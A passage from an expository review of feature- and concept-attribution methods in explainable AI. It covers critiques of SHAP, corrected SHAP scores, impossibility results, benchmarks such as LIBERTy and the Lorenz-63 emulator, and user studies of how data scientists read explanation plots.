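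Critics objected that the early counterexamples used classifiers and treated their class labels as numbers, so averaging the labels meant little. The two-feature model avoids this because its output is an ordinary quantity. Létoffé and colleagues also describe a continuous model whose output cannot change faster than a fixed rate. At the input they explain, $x_1$ gets an attribution of zero and $x_2$ gets ½, although fixing $x_1$ at its current value alone keeps the output constant.

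### Corrected SHAP scores

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function for these results and keep the Shapley formula. Their replacement comes from logic-based explanation, which looks for sets of features that guarantee a prediction. A set $S$ is sufficient if the prediction stays the same whenever the features in $S$ keep their current values, no matter what the other features are. For numerical outputs, "the same" means within a tolerance that the user chooses. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, which is one that stops being sufficient when any of its members is removed. The new value function is

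$$v(S) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } S \text{ is sufficient,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

In the two-feature example, only $x_1$ is sufficient alone. Adding $x_1$ therefore raises the value from 0 to 1 whichever feature is added first, so $x_1$ gets a score of 1 and $x_2$ gets 0. Marques-Silva and colleagues give another example with four yes-or-no features, where the first two are sufficient together but not alone. The corrected scores are ½, ½, 0 and 0, while the ordinary SHAP values are 0, 0, −0.042 and −0.208.

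The game resembles one that Shapley and Martin Shubik used in 1954 to measure voting power, where a voter gets credit for turning losing coalitions into winning ones. Irrelevant features always score zero, relevant features always score above zero, and renaming the classes does not change the scores.

These scores lose much of the information in SHAP values. They always add up to 1, have no sign, and are not in the units of the output. They can also hide large differences in how much features affect the output. Take $f(x_1, x_2) = 100x_1 + x_2$ at the input $(1,1)$, where each feature can be 0 or 1. With a tolerance of zero, both features are necessary to guarantee the output, so each gets ½, although $x_1$ changes the output by 100 and $x_2$ changes it by 1. With a tolerance of 1, the scores become 1 and 0. The scores can fairly be called "corrected" for identifying which features guarantee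 a prediction, but they are worse than SHAP values for measuring how much each feature changes it.

They are also hard to compute exactly, because proving that a set is sufficient means ruling out every input that could break the guarantee. Efficient algorithms exist for some types of classifier, but *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) argues that no score that respects relevance can be computed efficiently for d-DNNFs, a restricted kind of logical circuit, unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Such results concern the hardest cases. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (Vidal and Ferry, 2026) notes that many problems in generating explanations are NP-hard, but that better algorithms and hardware have made leading solvers for one broad class of such problems between a thousand and a million times faster since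 the early 2000s.

Marques-Silva and colleagues' software, nuSHAP, does not solve the problem exactly. It averages over random orders of the features and checks sufficiency only against a sample of inputs. A set of features passes if every sampled input that matches the current one on those features has the same prediction. The researchers acknowledge that the result is accurate for the sample but may not be for the model. If the sample were the bank's customer table, a customer number that the model ignores would pass the test alone, because no other row shares it. It would then receive credit, which is the error that the corrected scores are meant to prevent. Counting near matches reduces the problem, as it does for conditional SHAP values.

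Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP with the standard SHAP package on eleven datasets, using 50 test inputs from each tabular dataset and 20 images of handwritten digits. Both programs used the same sampled inputs. The researchers measured how much the two programs' top five features overlapped, giving more weight to higher-ranked features. The measure runs from 0 to 1, but two identical lists of five score about 0.97. The ranges below cover features ranked by SHAP value both with and without the sign.

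| Dataset | Features | Model | Mean overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 4 | Decision tree | 0.84 |
| Mux6 | 6 | Decision tree | 0.69–0.70 |
| Corral | 6 | Logistic regression | 0.50–0.53 |
| Adult | 14 | Logistic regression | 0.31–0.37 |
| Spambase | 57 | Nearest neighbours | 0.41–0.42 |
| Coil2000 | 85 | Boosted trees | 0.05–0.08 |
| DNA | 180 | Boosted trees | 0.17–0.43 |
| MNIST digits | 784 | Convolutional network | 0.00 |

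Létoffé and colleagues conclude that the two sets of results have essentially no correlation. That is too strong for the first three datasets, where the lists overlap a good deal. The overlap tends to fall as the number of features grows, which is partly to be expected when two different measures each pick five features from hundreds. The comparison confirms that the measures differ in practice, but not that SHAP is the wrong one, because the only standard of correctness is the definition built into nuSHAP.

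On the digits, nuSHAP took 49 seconds per explanation and SHAP took 281. On Iris, nuSHAP took 1.5 seconds and SHAP took almost no time. nuSHAP reused inputs that SHAP had already sampled, so its times may not include the sampling.

### Whether SHAP answers a different question

Defenders of SHAP can reply that it is meant to explain the difference between one prediction and the average prediction, not to identify relevant features. In the two-feature example, the output is ¼ above average, and the SHAP values of 0 and ¼ divide that difference correctly. The value for $x_1$ is 0 because learning $x_1$ first raises the expected output by ¼, learning it second lowers the expected output by ¼, and these two changes average to zero.

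*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023), an earlier paper in the same line of criticism, considers and rejects this reply. Its main argument is that a feature can be crucial to a prediction and still get a Shapley value of zero. It also quotes Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of zero, and treats the counterexamples as a disproof.

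Whether the counterexamples are a disproof depends on what "no influence" means. Shapley's rule gives zero to a player who adds nothing to any group. Although $x_2$ cannot change the output while $x_1 = 1$, it moves the output between −½ and 3/2 when $x_1 = 0$, so the rule doesn't apply to it. Nor does the rule imply its converse, since a player who gets zero may still add something to some groups. The counterexamples therefore refute the plain-English version of SHAP's mathematics that Štrumbelj and Kononenko gave, but not the mathematics itself.

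So the reply justifies the definition but only weakly justifies how people use it. A user who reads zero as "no effect", or a positive value as "more would help", is inferring something the definition doesn't support, and the name "importance" encourages this. Relevance can mislead in the opposite way. If a person at $(1,1)$ changes $x_1$ to 0, her output rises to 3/2 or falls to −½ depending on the value of $x_2$, even though $x_2$ is "irrelevant" and has a corrected score of zero.

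The same reply works better for suppressor variables, which help a model although they have no statistical association with the outcome. Suppose one column records a patient's weight while dressed and another records the weight of the clothes. A model can obtain the patient's true weight by subtracting the second from the first. The weight of the clothes is unrelated to the patient's health, but SHAP gives it a nonzero value whenever the clothes are heavier or lighter than average. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists SHAP, with either expectation, among the methods that attribute importance to such variables, and treats this as a flaw. It is a flaw if the user wants to find columns associated with disease, but the attribution is correct if the user wants to know what the model does, because the model subtracts the weight of the clothes.

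Some limits remain even when the question is chosen carefully. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete all at once when features are collinear, meaning that some of them nearly duplicate others. The proof relies on the fact that equally good models can depend on different features. For example, after retraining, the bank's model might use the income column from the tax office instead of the one from the application form. A ranking that changes with the model is not stable, one that stays the same is not faithful to both models, and one that ties the two columns is not complete.

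### Whether the limits carry over to concepts

Bilodeau and colleagues state their theorem for input features. Applying it to concepts is an inference from its assumptions, not a published result, but the inference is fairly direct when a method divides an output among concept amounts. The rest of the network, $y = h(uV^\top)$, is an ordinary model whose inputs are the concept amounts $u$, so marginal SHAP values for those amounts satisfy local accuracy and linearity.

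The first assumption holds for a concept that is clearly present in the photograph, because some of the background photographs will contain much more or much less of it. The theorem isn't needed for an absent concept, because a zero baseline always gives it an attribution of zero.

Whether the second assumption holds depends on the layer. The theorem doesn't apply at the penultimate layer or in a concept bottleneck, where the class score is a weighted sum of the concept amounts. An earlier layer may be followed by several layers of ReLU units. If these are large enough and the concept vectors are independent of one another, they can compute any piecewise linear function of the concept amounts, which satisfies the assumption. Two networks could then give stripes the same attribution for a photograph, even though slightly more of the stripes concept would raise the zebra score in one and lower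 it in the other. Explanations that use concepts instead of pixels are easier to read, but they can still have this limitation.

The two-feature counterexample applies unchanged to concepts. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ indicate whether two concepts are present, the SHAP values are again 0 and ¼.

The remedy also applies to concept-level explanations and takes little computation. An analyst can increase the amount of stripes in $u$, run the remaining layers and read the score. This tests how the network responds to altered activations, which may not match those of any real photograph. Testing the effect of adding real stripes requires editing the image.

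The theorem does not cover TCAV, because TCAV uses gradients, which do not have local accuracy. For a single photograph, if the directional derivative is not zero, its sign correctly shows whether a small enough step along the concept vector raises or lowers the model's output. The sign may be wrong for larger steps. The TCAV score combines results from many photographs, so it does not describe any single one.

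The theorem also does not cover ConceptSHAP, which divides a network's accuracy over a dataset among concepts and so involves no single input or neighbourhood. But ConceptSHAP cannot reveal local behaviour either. Suppose two networks share all their layers up to the one with the concepts, and each labels an image "zebra" if its zebra score is above zero. The first network's score is the amount of stripes minus 1. The second network's score is the same up to an amount of 2, then falls slowly towards zero without reaching it. For a photograph with an amount of 3, more stripes would raise the first score and lower the second. Yet the two networks assign the same label for any activations, so every set of concepts has the same completeness score in both, and the ConceptSHAP values are identical.

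ConceptSHAP does avoid one problem with SHAP, because positive and negative contributions cannot cancel. Adding a concept never lowers the completeness score, since the best function $g$ for rebuilding the activations can ignore a concept that doesn't help. A ConceptSHAP value of zero therefore means that the concept adds nothing to accuracy in any combination with the others. These results assume the best $g$, and the small network used in practice may fall short of it.

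## Tests on models whose behaviour is known

The proofs show that attributions can mislead someone who wants to know how a model behaves, but not how often they do so for models trained on real data. Measuring how often requires a known correct answer to compare each explanation with. Researchers get one by querying the model many times, generating the data from a rule they chose, or training a model to imitate equations from physics.

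### Turning an 8 into a 3

Lundberg and Lee (2017) ran an early test of this type on a convolutional network that recognises handwritten digits. For images of an 8, they used each attribution method to find the pixels that most favoured "8" over "3". They masked 20% of the pixels, about 157 of 784, and measured how far the network's log-odds moved from 8 towards 3. The design came from the paper that introduced DeepLIFT.

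Lundberg and Lee compared SHAP and LIME, each using 50,000 samples, with two versions of DeepLIFT, the newer of which approximates Shapley values more closely. They concluded from the results on 20 random images that better estimates of SHAP values were preferable.

The ideal answer in this test is the set of 157 pixels whose removal changes the output most. Nobody can find that set by trying every combination, so the test ranks the methods against each other without showing how close the winner came to the ideal. The ranking can also depend on how many pixels the researchers mask. Take a model with three pixels,

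$$f = 3\max(x_1, x_2) + x_3,$$

where every pixel equals 1 and masking sets it to 0. The SHAP values with a baseline of 0 are 1.5, 1.5 and 1. A rival method scores each pixel by how much the output falls when that pixel alone disappears, which gives 0, 0 and 1. If the test masks one pixel, SHAP picks $x_1$ or $x_2$ and the output doesn't change, while the rival picks $x_3$ and the output falls by 1. If the test masks two, SHAP removes $x_1$ and $x_2$ and the output falls by 3, while the rival still achieves only 1. SHAP loses the first contest and wins the second, with the same model and the same attributions.

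### Eight datasets and two questions

A method scores well on masking tests if it finds pixels that matter together, but a rejected loan applicant is more likely to ask about one entry at a time. Bilodeau and colleagues directly tested how well methods answer questions about single entries, following up on their theorem that methods which are both locally accurate and linear can do no better than guessing in the worst case.

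The experiments used five tabular datasets (the origin of wines, credit approval, chess outcomes, the location of proteins in *E. coli* and the age of abalone) and three image datasets (handwritten digits, items of clothing and small colour photographs). For each dataset, ten neural networks were trained from different random seeds and 20 test examples were explained.

The networks themselves supplied the right answers. For each example and feature, Bilodeau and colleagues made 20 copies in which only that feature varied, spread evenly over 10% of its range in either direction. From the outputs for these copies, they answered two questions:

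- Direction: does raising the feature raise the output? The answer is yes if the average output is higher for the copies with a raised value than for those with a lowered value.
- Response: does the output react noticeably to the feature? The answer is yes if the output varies more across the copies than it does for 80% of similar perturbations, which they estimated from 100 other examples.

They then tried to recover these answers from the attributions alone. For direction, they answered yes if the attribution exceeded a threshold, and for response, if its magnitude did. They tried 40 thresholds for each and plotted the true positive rate against the false positive rate. An uninformative method falls on the diagonal of this plot, where sensitivity and specificity add up to 1.

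SHAP and integrated gradients performed close to random guessing in almost all of the experiments. The plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, did much better than guessing on some tabular datasets and no better on others. On images, every method was close to guessing. Results were similar for perturbation ranges from 1% to 50%.

The direction result reflects how people read SHAP values more than what the values contain. Even in a linear model, a feature's SHAP value has the wrong sign for judging direction whenever the feature is below its average. If that happens half the time, SHAP lands on the diagonal. Bilodeau and colleagues' rule is still fair to test, because other researchers had used the sign and size of SHAP values and integrated gradients this way.

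The same effect may also explain why integrated gradients generally did worse in their tests with a baseline of zero, which was each feature's average after rescaling, than with every feature at its minimum. For a linear model, integrated gradients returns each feature's weight times its difference from the baseline. No value lies below the minimum, so with that baseline every nonzero attribution has the same sign as its weight.

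The rule for the response question ignores signs, so they cannot explain a failure on it. The near-random curves for that question are therefore stronger evidence against SHAP, at least for the tables.

The image results are harder to interpret. Bilodeau and colleagues tested ten individual pixels per image, but estimated SHAP by blocking out groups of pixels, because there are too many subsets of single pixels to sample well. A small change to one pixel barely affects the output of an image classifier, and at very narrow ranges the computed output did not change at all. The gradient also failed on images, even though it correctly describes small enough changes. These results confirm that none of the methods predicts the effect of a single pixel well, but few users of an image classifier need to know that effect.

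### An emulator with known physics

Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, took their right answers from physics. They used the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that Edward Lorenz derived from a simplified model of convection in a fluid:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = 10(y - x), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = x(28 - z) - y, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = xy - \tfrac{8}{3}z.$$

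The system is chaotic. In some states a small disturbance makes little difference to the forecast, and in others it sends the system along a very different path.

The researchers trained a network with three hidden layers to take the current $x$, $y$ and $z$ and forecast their values 0.25 time units later. The training, validation and test data came from 200,000 steps of a simulation, and the network's forecasts accounted for 99.99% of the variance in the test data. The researchers then explained its forecasts at points from a separate simulation, usually 4,000 points. Three inputs have only eight subsets, so Shapley methods can evaluate them all.

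Higgs and colleagues derived a separate reference explanation for each family of methods from the equations, without using the network. One family measures sensitivity, a second multiplies sensitivity by the current value, and a third divides up the difference from a baseline that the user chooses. The equation for $z$ shows why a single reference would not work, for example when explaining the effect of $x$ on how fast $z$ is rising when $x = -5$ and $y = -8$.

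| Family | Calculation | Result for $x$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity: the plain gradient | $y$ | −8 |
| Gradient times input | $x \cdot y$ | +40 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP, baseline $x = y = 0$ | $\tfrac{1}{2}xy$ | +20 |
| Integrated gradients and SHAP, baseline $x = -10$, $y = -8$ | $(-5 + 10) \cdot (-8)$ | −40 |

All four results are correct. The −8 means that raising $x$ slightly would slow the rise of $z$. Compared with a state where $x$ and $y$ are zero, the product $xy$ makes $z$ rise faster by 40, and $x$ gets half the credit. Higgs and colleagues conclude that the families measure different things and differ most sharply in the sign of the influence. Many published summaries discard the sign by averaging absolute values.

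They also report that the network's sensitivities and attributions can be furthest from the physical references where its forecasts are best. This is possible because a network can have accurate outputs but inaccurate slopes. For example, if the true function is $f(x)$ and a network has learned $f(x) + 0.01\sin(100x)$, its output is wrong by at most 0.01, but its slope can be wrong by as much as 1.

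The example also shows a limit of judging an explanation method against known physics. The gradient of the network with the sine term would describe that network exactly and still disagree with physics. Such a test is useful to a meteorologist who wants to know whether an emulator has learned real dynamics, because it catches errors in the network as well as in the explanation. Someone choosing an explanation method would need to separate the two kinds of error, for instance by also measuring how the network's output changes when its inputs change.

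### Finding five shapes among fifteen

Concept-level methods need a different kind of test, because an analyst has to find the concepts before scoring them. Yeh and colleagues built images for which they knew the right concepts. Each of 15 shapes appeared in an image with probability ½, independently of the others, in a random colour and position. A network learned to predict 15 yes-or-no labels for every image, which followed logical rules involving only five of the shapes. For example, one label was whether the third shape was present, and another was whether exactly one of the second and third shapes was present.

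Yeh and colleagues used each of several methods to extract five concepts from the network, then showed people the ten image patches closest to each concept. The 20 participants, graduate students with some knowledge of machine learning, picked the most common and coherent shape for each concept from the list of 15. The correct answers were the five relevant shapes. Each participant saw the results of two randomly chosen methods, so eight people judged each method.

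| Method | Relevant shapes found, out of 5 | Answers that matched the most common answer, out of 5 | Automated alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues' method | 5.0 | 5.0 | 0.98 |
| PCA | 3.9 | 4.4 | 0.88 |
| K-means | 3.8 | 4.8 | 0.86 |
| ACE with patches | 3.0 | 4.6 | 0.74 |
| ACE with image segments | 2.8 | 4.8 | – |

The last column shows how accurately the best-matching concept vectors predict whether each relevant shape is in an image. This measure doesn't depend on human judgement.

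People agreed strongly about what they saw even when the method had found the wrong concepts. With K-means, they gave the most common answer for 4.8 of the five concepts on average, but identified only 3.8 of the relevant shapes. Studies of concept discovery often test whether people find the concepts coherent, but in this test coherence was a poor guide to whether the network used them.

The methods failed in different ways. ACE returned one shape twice, one PCA concept showed two shapes in all ten patches, and one K-means concept showed a shape unrelated to the labels. ACE also chose its concepts by TCAV score, which can miss concepts that matter only in combination, as in the exclusive-or rules that defined several of the labels.

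Yeh and colleagues' method had some advantages here. They set every method to return five concepts, which was the correct number, but nobody knows the correct number for a real network. Their method also looks for concepts that predict the labels well, and they had built the labels from five shapes. Its success didn't depend on careful tuning, though, since completeness and alignment both stayed above 0.93 over a wide range of settings.

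The test covers discovery only. Yeh and colleagues could also have used the logical rules to check the ConceptSHAP values, but they don't report such a check. For the label that depends on the third shape alone, that shape should get all the credit, and for an exclusive-or of two shapes, each should get half.

### Adding phrases to film reviews

Yeh and colleagues came closer to testing the ConceptSHAP values in an experiment on film reviews, although nobody knew in advance which concepts the network used. The network had 90% accuracy after training on 37,500 reviews. For each concept, they added five phrases to every review, chosen at random from the 500 closest to that concept.

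Concept 2, the mildly negative one, had the highest ConceptSHAP value but only the third-largest effect on the average score. Concept 4, the strongly positive one, had the lowest value but the second-largest effect, a change of 0.162. The two rankings agree on the order of three of the six pairs of concepts, the average for a random ranking, but four concepts are too few to judge a method by.

The paper's appendix doesn't explain why the four values add up to 0.07 less than the completeness score. It says only that Yeh and colleagues used Kernel SHAP's regression, which should not create a gap with just 16 groups of concepts. A score of 0.07 for the empty set would account for the gap, but if the reviews were evenly split, it would mean classifying about 53% of them correctly without any concepts, so the difference remains unexplained.

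### Causal concept effects

Adding stock phrases to a review is a crude way to change a concept. In 2019, Yash Goyal, Uri Shalit and Been Kim defined the quantity that such experiments try to measure, the causal concept effect. For a concept $C$ that changes from $c$ to $c'$, it is

$$\mathrm{CaCE}_f = E[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(C = c')] - E[f(X) \mid \mathrm{do}(C = c)],$$

where $f$ is the model and $X$ is a random input. The individual version concerns one input $x$. If $\tilde{x}$ is the text that would have existed had the concept been different and everything else about its origin the same, the individual effect is $f(\tilde{x}) - f(x)$. The text $\tilde{x}$ is called a counterfactual.

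Suppose a model reads a job applicant's statement and gives probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for "weak", "qualified" and "outstanding". For the counterfactual statement, in which the applicant has a master's degree, it gives 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The individual effect of the degree is the difference, $(-0.2, +0.1, +0.1)$.

The difficulty is obtaining $\tilde{x}$. For CEBaB, a benchmark that Eldar Abraham and colleagues published in 2022, annotators produced it by rewriting restaurant reviews so that one of four concepts changed. The researchers then compared a sentiment model's outputs for the two versions to measure the concept's effect. Many popular explanation methods estimated these effects badly, often no better than a simple baseline that retrieved another review with matching concepts.

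In *LIBERTy*, Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) criticise that design because the reviews are short, the four concepts are related in simple ways, and a rewritten review is only an annotator's guess at what the customer would have written. Their benchmark, also called LIBERTy, replaces the annotators with a causal model that generates the texts, so researchers can rerun the process with one concept changed.

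### How LIBERTy makes a counterfactual

A structural causal model calculates each variable from its causes and some random noise. In LIBERTy's model of job applications, education depends on race, age group and gender:

$$\text{education} = \mathrm{round}\bigl(0.4\,(\text{race} + \text{age} + \text{gender}) + \varepsilon\bigr).$$

Each concept has a whole-number value. For example, gender is 0 for women and 1 for men, and education runs from 0 for high school to 3 for a doctorate. The noise is $\varepsilon$. Work experience depends on age and education in a similar way, and the applicant's quality depends on education, experience, volunteering and certificates. Toker and colleagues based these links loosely on US labour statistics and don't claim the links describe the real world.

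A Black woman aged 33 to 44, for example, has race 0, age 1 and gender 0. If her noise term for education is 0, her education value is 0.4, which rounds to 0, meaning she finished high school. To create her male counterfactual, the researchers keep every noise term, set gender to 1 and recalculate. Education becomes 0.8, which rounds to 1, a bachelor's degree. If the noise term for work experience is −0.1, work experience also rises, from the lowest band (2–5 years) to the middle one (6–10 years).

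GPT-4o then writes a personal statement from each set of values. Both statements use the same outline, taken from a real statement, and the same invented persona with motives and anecdotes. The researchers switch off random sampling so that the same instructions always produce the same text. Otherwise, the two statements could tell unrelated stories.

LIBERTy contains three datasets of this kind, with texts that average 311 to 351 words.

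| Dataset | Text | What the model predicts | Concepts | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workplace violence | A nurse's interview with human resources | No violence, verbal or physical | Gender, age, race, department and three others | 1,317 |
| Disease detection | A post on a medical forum | Migraine, sinusitis or influenza | Seven symptoms | 932 |
| CV screening | A personal statement | One of three levels of quality | Gender, race, age, education and four others | 998 |

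In the disease data, the illness causes the symptoms, so removing a headache from the post does not change the patient's illness, but it can rightly change a model's diagnosis. The right answer in LIBERTy is always the effect on the model.

Thirteen annotators checked a sample of the texts. They found 94% of the intended concept values on average, but only 85% in the personal statements. They rated pairs of texts 4.4 out of 5 for how plausibly the same person could have written both in two parallel worlds.

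The texts in a pair can still differ in ways nobody specified. In one published example, the researchers changed an applicant's socioeconomic background from low to medium and kept her other listed attributes the same. The new statement also says that she raised client engagement and has taken opportunities to lead teams, which the original doesn't mention. If a model scores the new statement higher, LIBERTy counts the whole increase as an effect of background. This follows from the definition, since GPT-4o is part of the process that generates the text, but it is misleading for someone who wants to know whether the model reacts to the words about background.

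### Two measures of success

Toker and colleagues score each explanation in two ways. Error distance is the average of three measures of the gap between the estimated and true effects, and a perfect method scores 0. Order-faithfulness measures only whether the explanation ranks changes correctly. For two concept changes, it compares the difference between their true effects with the difference between their estimated effects, and the score is the share of entries where the two differences have the same sign.

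Suppose the true effects of changing education and age are $(-0.20, 0.10, 0.10)$ and $(-0.05, 0.00, 0.05)$. Subtracting the age effects from the education effects gives the signs $(-,+,+)$. If an explanation estimates the effects as $(-0.10, 0.05, 0.05)$ and $(-0.12, 0.08, 0.04)$, the same subtraction gives $(+,-,+)$. The signs agree in one of the three entries, so order-faithfulness is ⅓. Random ordering would score about 0.5 if there were no ties.

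This second measure makes it possible to include methods like ConceptSHAP, whose scores are not in the units of the model's output.

The benchmark covers five language models, none newer than 2024. The researchers trained DeBERTa, T5 and a small version of Qwen-2.5 on 1,500 texts per dataset, and gave Llama-3.1 and GPT-4o only instructions. They tested four approaches to explanation:

- Counterfactual generation has another language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, edit the text to change the concept.
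- Matching searches a set of 500 existing texts for the three most similar ones that have the desired value of the concept, and compares the model's outputs. Five versions define similarity differently.
- Erasure removes the information about a concept that a linear classifier could read from the model's activations. The version tested is LEACE.
- ConceptSHAP gives each concept a Shapley value, here with concept vectors from TCAV.

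### Estimating the effect on one text

These are the average results for explanations of single texts. ConceptSHAP is missing because it describes a whole dataset.

| Method | Error distance | Order-faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the same task | 0.34 | 0.74 |
| Matching on predicted concept probabilities | 0.44 | 0.69 |
| Matching on predicted concept values | 0.45 | 0.69 |
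| Matching, general sentence similarity | 0.49 | 0.65 |
| Matching, pretrained DeBERTa | 0.51 | 0.64 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.55 | 0.49 |
| LEACE (disease data only) | 0.65 | 0.46 |

Even the best method put about a quarter of the comparisons in the wrong order on average, and its results varied widely between models. It scored 0.88 for order-faithfulness when explaining DeBERTa, 0.70 for GPT-4o and about 0.58 for Llama. The method finds similar texts with a DeBERTa network trained to predict the same label, so when it explains DeBERTa, it uses a near-copy of that model. The GPT-4o result is probably a better guide to how the method would do on a model that someone else trained.

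On CEBaB, counterfactual generation had beaten matching. Toker and colleagues suggest that a language model edits a review much as a human annotator would, so it reproduces CEBaB's reference texts without necessarily capturing the causal effect. In LIBERTy, a good counterfactual also has to include indirect changes, such as the extra education in the example above. An editor without access to the causal model can only guess at those changes.

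Their tests of different editing instructions don't fully support this account. They used instructions that named the concepts allowed to change as a consequence of the edit, and they describe these as the best of four versions. But in their CV-screening results, telling the editor to keep all other concepts fixed worked slightly better, with an order-faithfulness of 0.58 against 0.54. That gap is too small to affect the comparison with matching.

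Ties probably lower some of the scores, such as the 0.10 that counterfactual generation reached for Llama on the disease data, far below random ordering. If two edits both leave the model's prediction unchanged, the estimated difference between them is zero, which matches neither a positive nor a negative sign.

### ConceptSHAP's ranking of concepts

To test explanations of a whole dataset, Toker and colleagues ranked the concepts by the average size of their causal effects and measured how often each method put a pair of concepts in the right order. They ran ConceptSHAP only on the three models they trained themselves. The averages below cover those three models for every method.

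| Method | Workplace violence | Disease detection | CV screening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching, using a model trained on the same task | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.85 |
| Counterfactual generation | 0.81 | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| LEACE | – | 0.62 | – |
| ConceptSHAP with TCAV vectors | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.46 |

The figures come from the scores for each model because a few of the printed averages don't match those scores. For example, ConceptSHAP's printed average for CV screening is 0.448, but its scores for each model average 0.464.

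ConceptSHAP scored above 0.5 in only three of the nine combinations of model and dataset. A random ranking of seven concepts often scores between about 0.35 and 0.65, so these results don't prove that ConceptSHAP is worse than chance, but they give no sign that it is better. The published lists of top concepts don't show an advantage over chance either. For Qwen on workplace violence, the three most important concepts were gender, department and age, while ConceptSHAP's top three were gender, race and seniority. For DeBERTa on disease detection, they were light sensitivity, facial pain and dizziness, while ConceptSHAP's were dizziness, nasal congestion and weakness. ConceptSHAP got one of the three right each time, whereas picking three of the seven concepts at random would get 1.3 right on average.

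The method may suit some of these concepts badly, because a TCAV vector separates examples with a concept from examples without it, and every applicant has a race and an age. Toker and colleagues restricted LEACE to the disease data for this reason, since a symptom can be absent. This mismatch could explain poor results for race and age, but not for the disease data, where ConceptSHAP did worst.

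A better defence is that ConceptSHAP and the benchmark measure different things. ConceptSHAP scores a concept by how much it helps recover the correct labels, while the benchmark scores it by how much it changes the model's predictions. The film reviews showed how much these can differ. The concept vectors also came from only 500 texts per dataset, and the results might improve with more. Still, the results are evidence against using ConceptSHAP to predict which concept would change a model's output most, at least for language models of this size.

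### How strongly the models react

The same pairs of texts show how much a concept changes each model's predictions, without any explanation method. Toker and colleagues added up the absolute changes in the three class probabilities and averaged the totals over many pairs. For the two datasets where the concepts influence the label, they also calculated the effect in the causal model itself. These are some of the figures for workplace violence.

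| | Gender | Age | Race | Department |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True effect on the label | 1.27 | 1.15 | 0.48 | 1.23 |
| Qwen-2.5, trained on the data | 1.31 | 1.05 | 0.69 | 1.31 |
| DeBERTa, trained on the data | 1.19 | 0.76 | 0.35 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, instructions only | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.72 | 1.20 |
| Llama-3.1, instructions only | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.23 |

Qwen came closest to the true effects. DeBERTa had similar accuracy, 74% against 73%, but department affected its predictions only half as much as it should have, a difference that accuracy alone would not have revealed.

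Toker and colleagues believe that GPT-4o and Llama react less to demographic concepts because their developers trained them to. The table supports this only in part. Llama reacted weakly to everything, including department. GPT-4o reacted less than the trained models to gender and age, but its reaction to race was the strongest of the five models. In CV screening, however, it reacted less to race than the three trained models did (0.42 against 0.52 to 0.74).

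### Scoring features and concepts on the same model

None of these experiments evaluates both feature attributions and concept attributions against the same correct answer on the same model. The digit test and Bilodeau and colleagues' experiments cover only features, while Yeh and colleagues' tests and LIBERTy cover only concepts. In the Lorenz system, features and concepts are nearly the same, because each input is already a quantity a physicist would name.

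An analyst could use LIBERTy's texts to test SHAP directly, by adding up the SHAP values of the words that express each concept and comparing the totals with the causal effects. The result would depend on which causal effect is used, however. Suppose a model adds 0.1 to an applicant's score for words that identify him as a man and 0.3 for a bachelor's degree. In the counterfactual described earlier, changing the applicant from a woman to a man also adds the degree, so the causal effect of gender is 0.4. SHAP values that compare the two texts would give 0.1 to the words about gender and 0.3 to the words about the degree. The SHAP total for gender would therefore be 0.3 lower than the causal effect, even though it describes the model correctly.

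A fairer comparison would use the direct effect of gender, which is 0.1 here. This is the effect of changing gender while holding education and gender's other consequences fixed. Researchers can calculate both direct and total effects with LIBERTy's causal models.

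## Studies of how people use these explanations

A correct attribution can still mislead someone who misreads it. Finding out how often that happens requires studying people, which researchers have done in several ways.

### Dividing credit in two small stories

In the user study in Lundberg and Lee's 2017 paper, participants wrote explanations instead of reading them. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do short tasks for pay, divided the credit in two stories. In one, 30 workers divided a sickness score between fever and cough. In the other, 52 divided a $5 profit among three men. Lundberg and Lee compared the most common answer to each story with explanations from SHAP, LIME and DeepLIFT, and found that SHAP agreed with people much more closely than the other methods.

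In "A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions" (2017), Lundberg and Lee assumed that a good explanation should match the one given by a person who understands the model. The workers in their study knew the rule behind each total they were asked to divide, whereas a loan officer who uses SHAP usually doesn't know how the bank's model works. The study therefore tested whether Shapley's way of dividing credit seems natural, not whether people learn anything from the result.

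Workers can also disagree widely even when one answer is the most common. If 12 of the 30 workers had given one answer and the other 18 had each given a different one, the answer from those 12 would have represented the whole group. The SHAP values for the sickness story also depend on what it means for a symptom to be missing.

### Data scientists reading SHAP plots

*Interpreting Interpretability* (Kaur, Nori and colleagues, 2020) studied data scientists. The researchers first interviewed six about common problems in their work, then built those problems into a dataset of incomes from the 1994 US census. They gave 11 others the data, a model that predicted who earned more than $50,000, and a tool for explaining the model. Five used the SHAP package, and six used a generalised additive model (GAM), which is a sum of functions that each depend on one feature, so an analyst can plot every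 function directly.

| Problem | What the researchers did | Participants who noticed, out of 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Badly filled gaps | Changed the age of 10% of high earners to 38, the average age | 4 |
| Duplicate categories | Gave federal employees three different labels | 1 |
| Redundant features | Recorded education in two columns | 3 |
| Arbitrary categories | Grouped weekly working hours into four bands | 3 |
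| Changes over time | Asked whether the 1994 model would work on current data | 10 |
| Too few examples | Asked how to improve the model using 20 misclassified people | 8 |

Kaur and colleagues counted any sign of confusion or suspicion as noticing a problem, but no more than four participants noticed any one of the problems hidden in the data. Most participants noticed two other problems, both of which were limitations that came up in the questions. Participants still rated their understanding of the plots at 5.6 out of 7 on average.

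The model had learned that 38-year-olds earn more, so the problem with age was visible in the plots. One SHAP user checked the averages in the data and concluded, "Test of means says the same thing as SHAP about Age. All's good!" The explanation was accurate, but the user took it as a sign that the data were sound.

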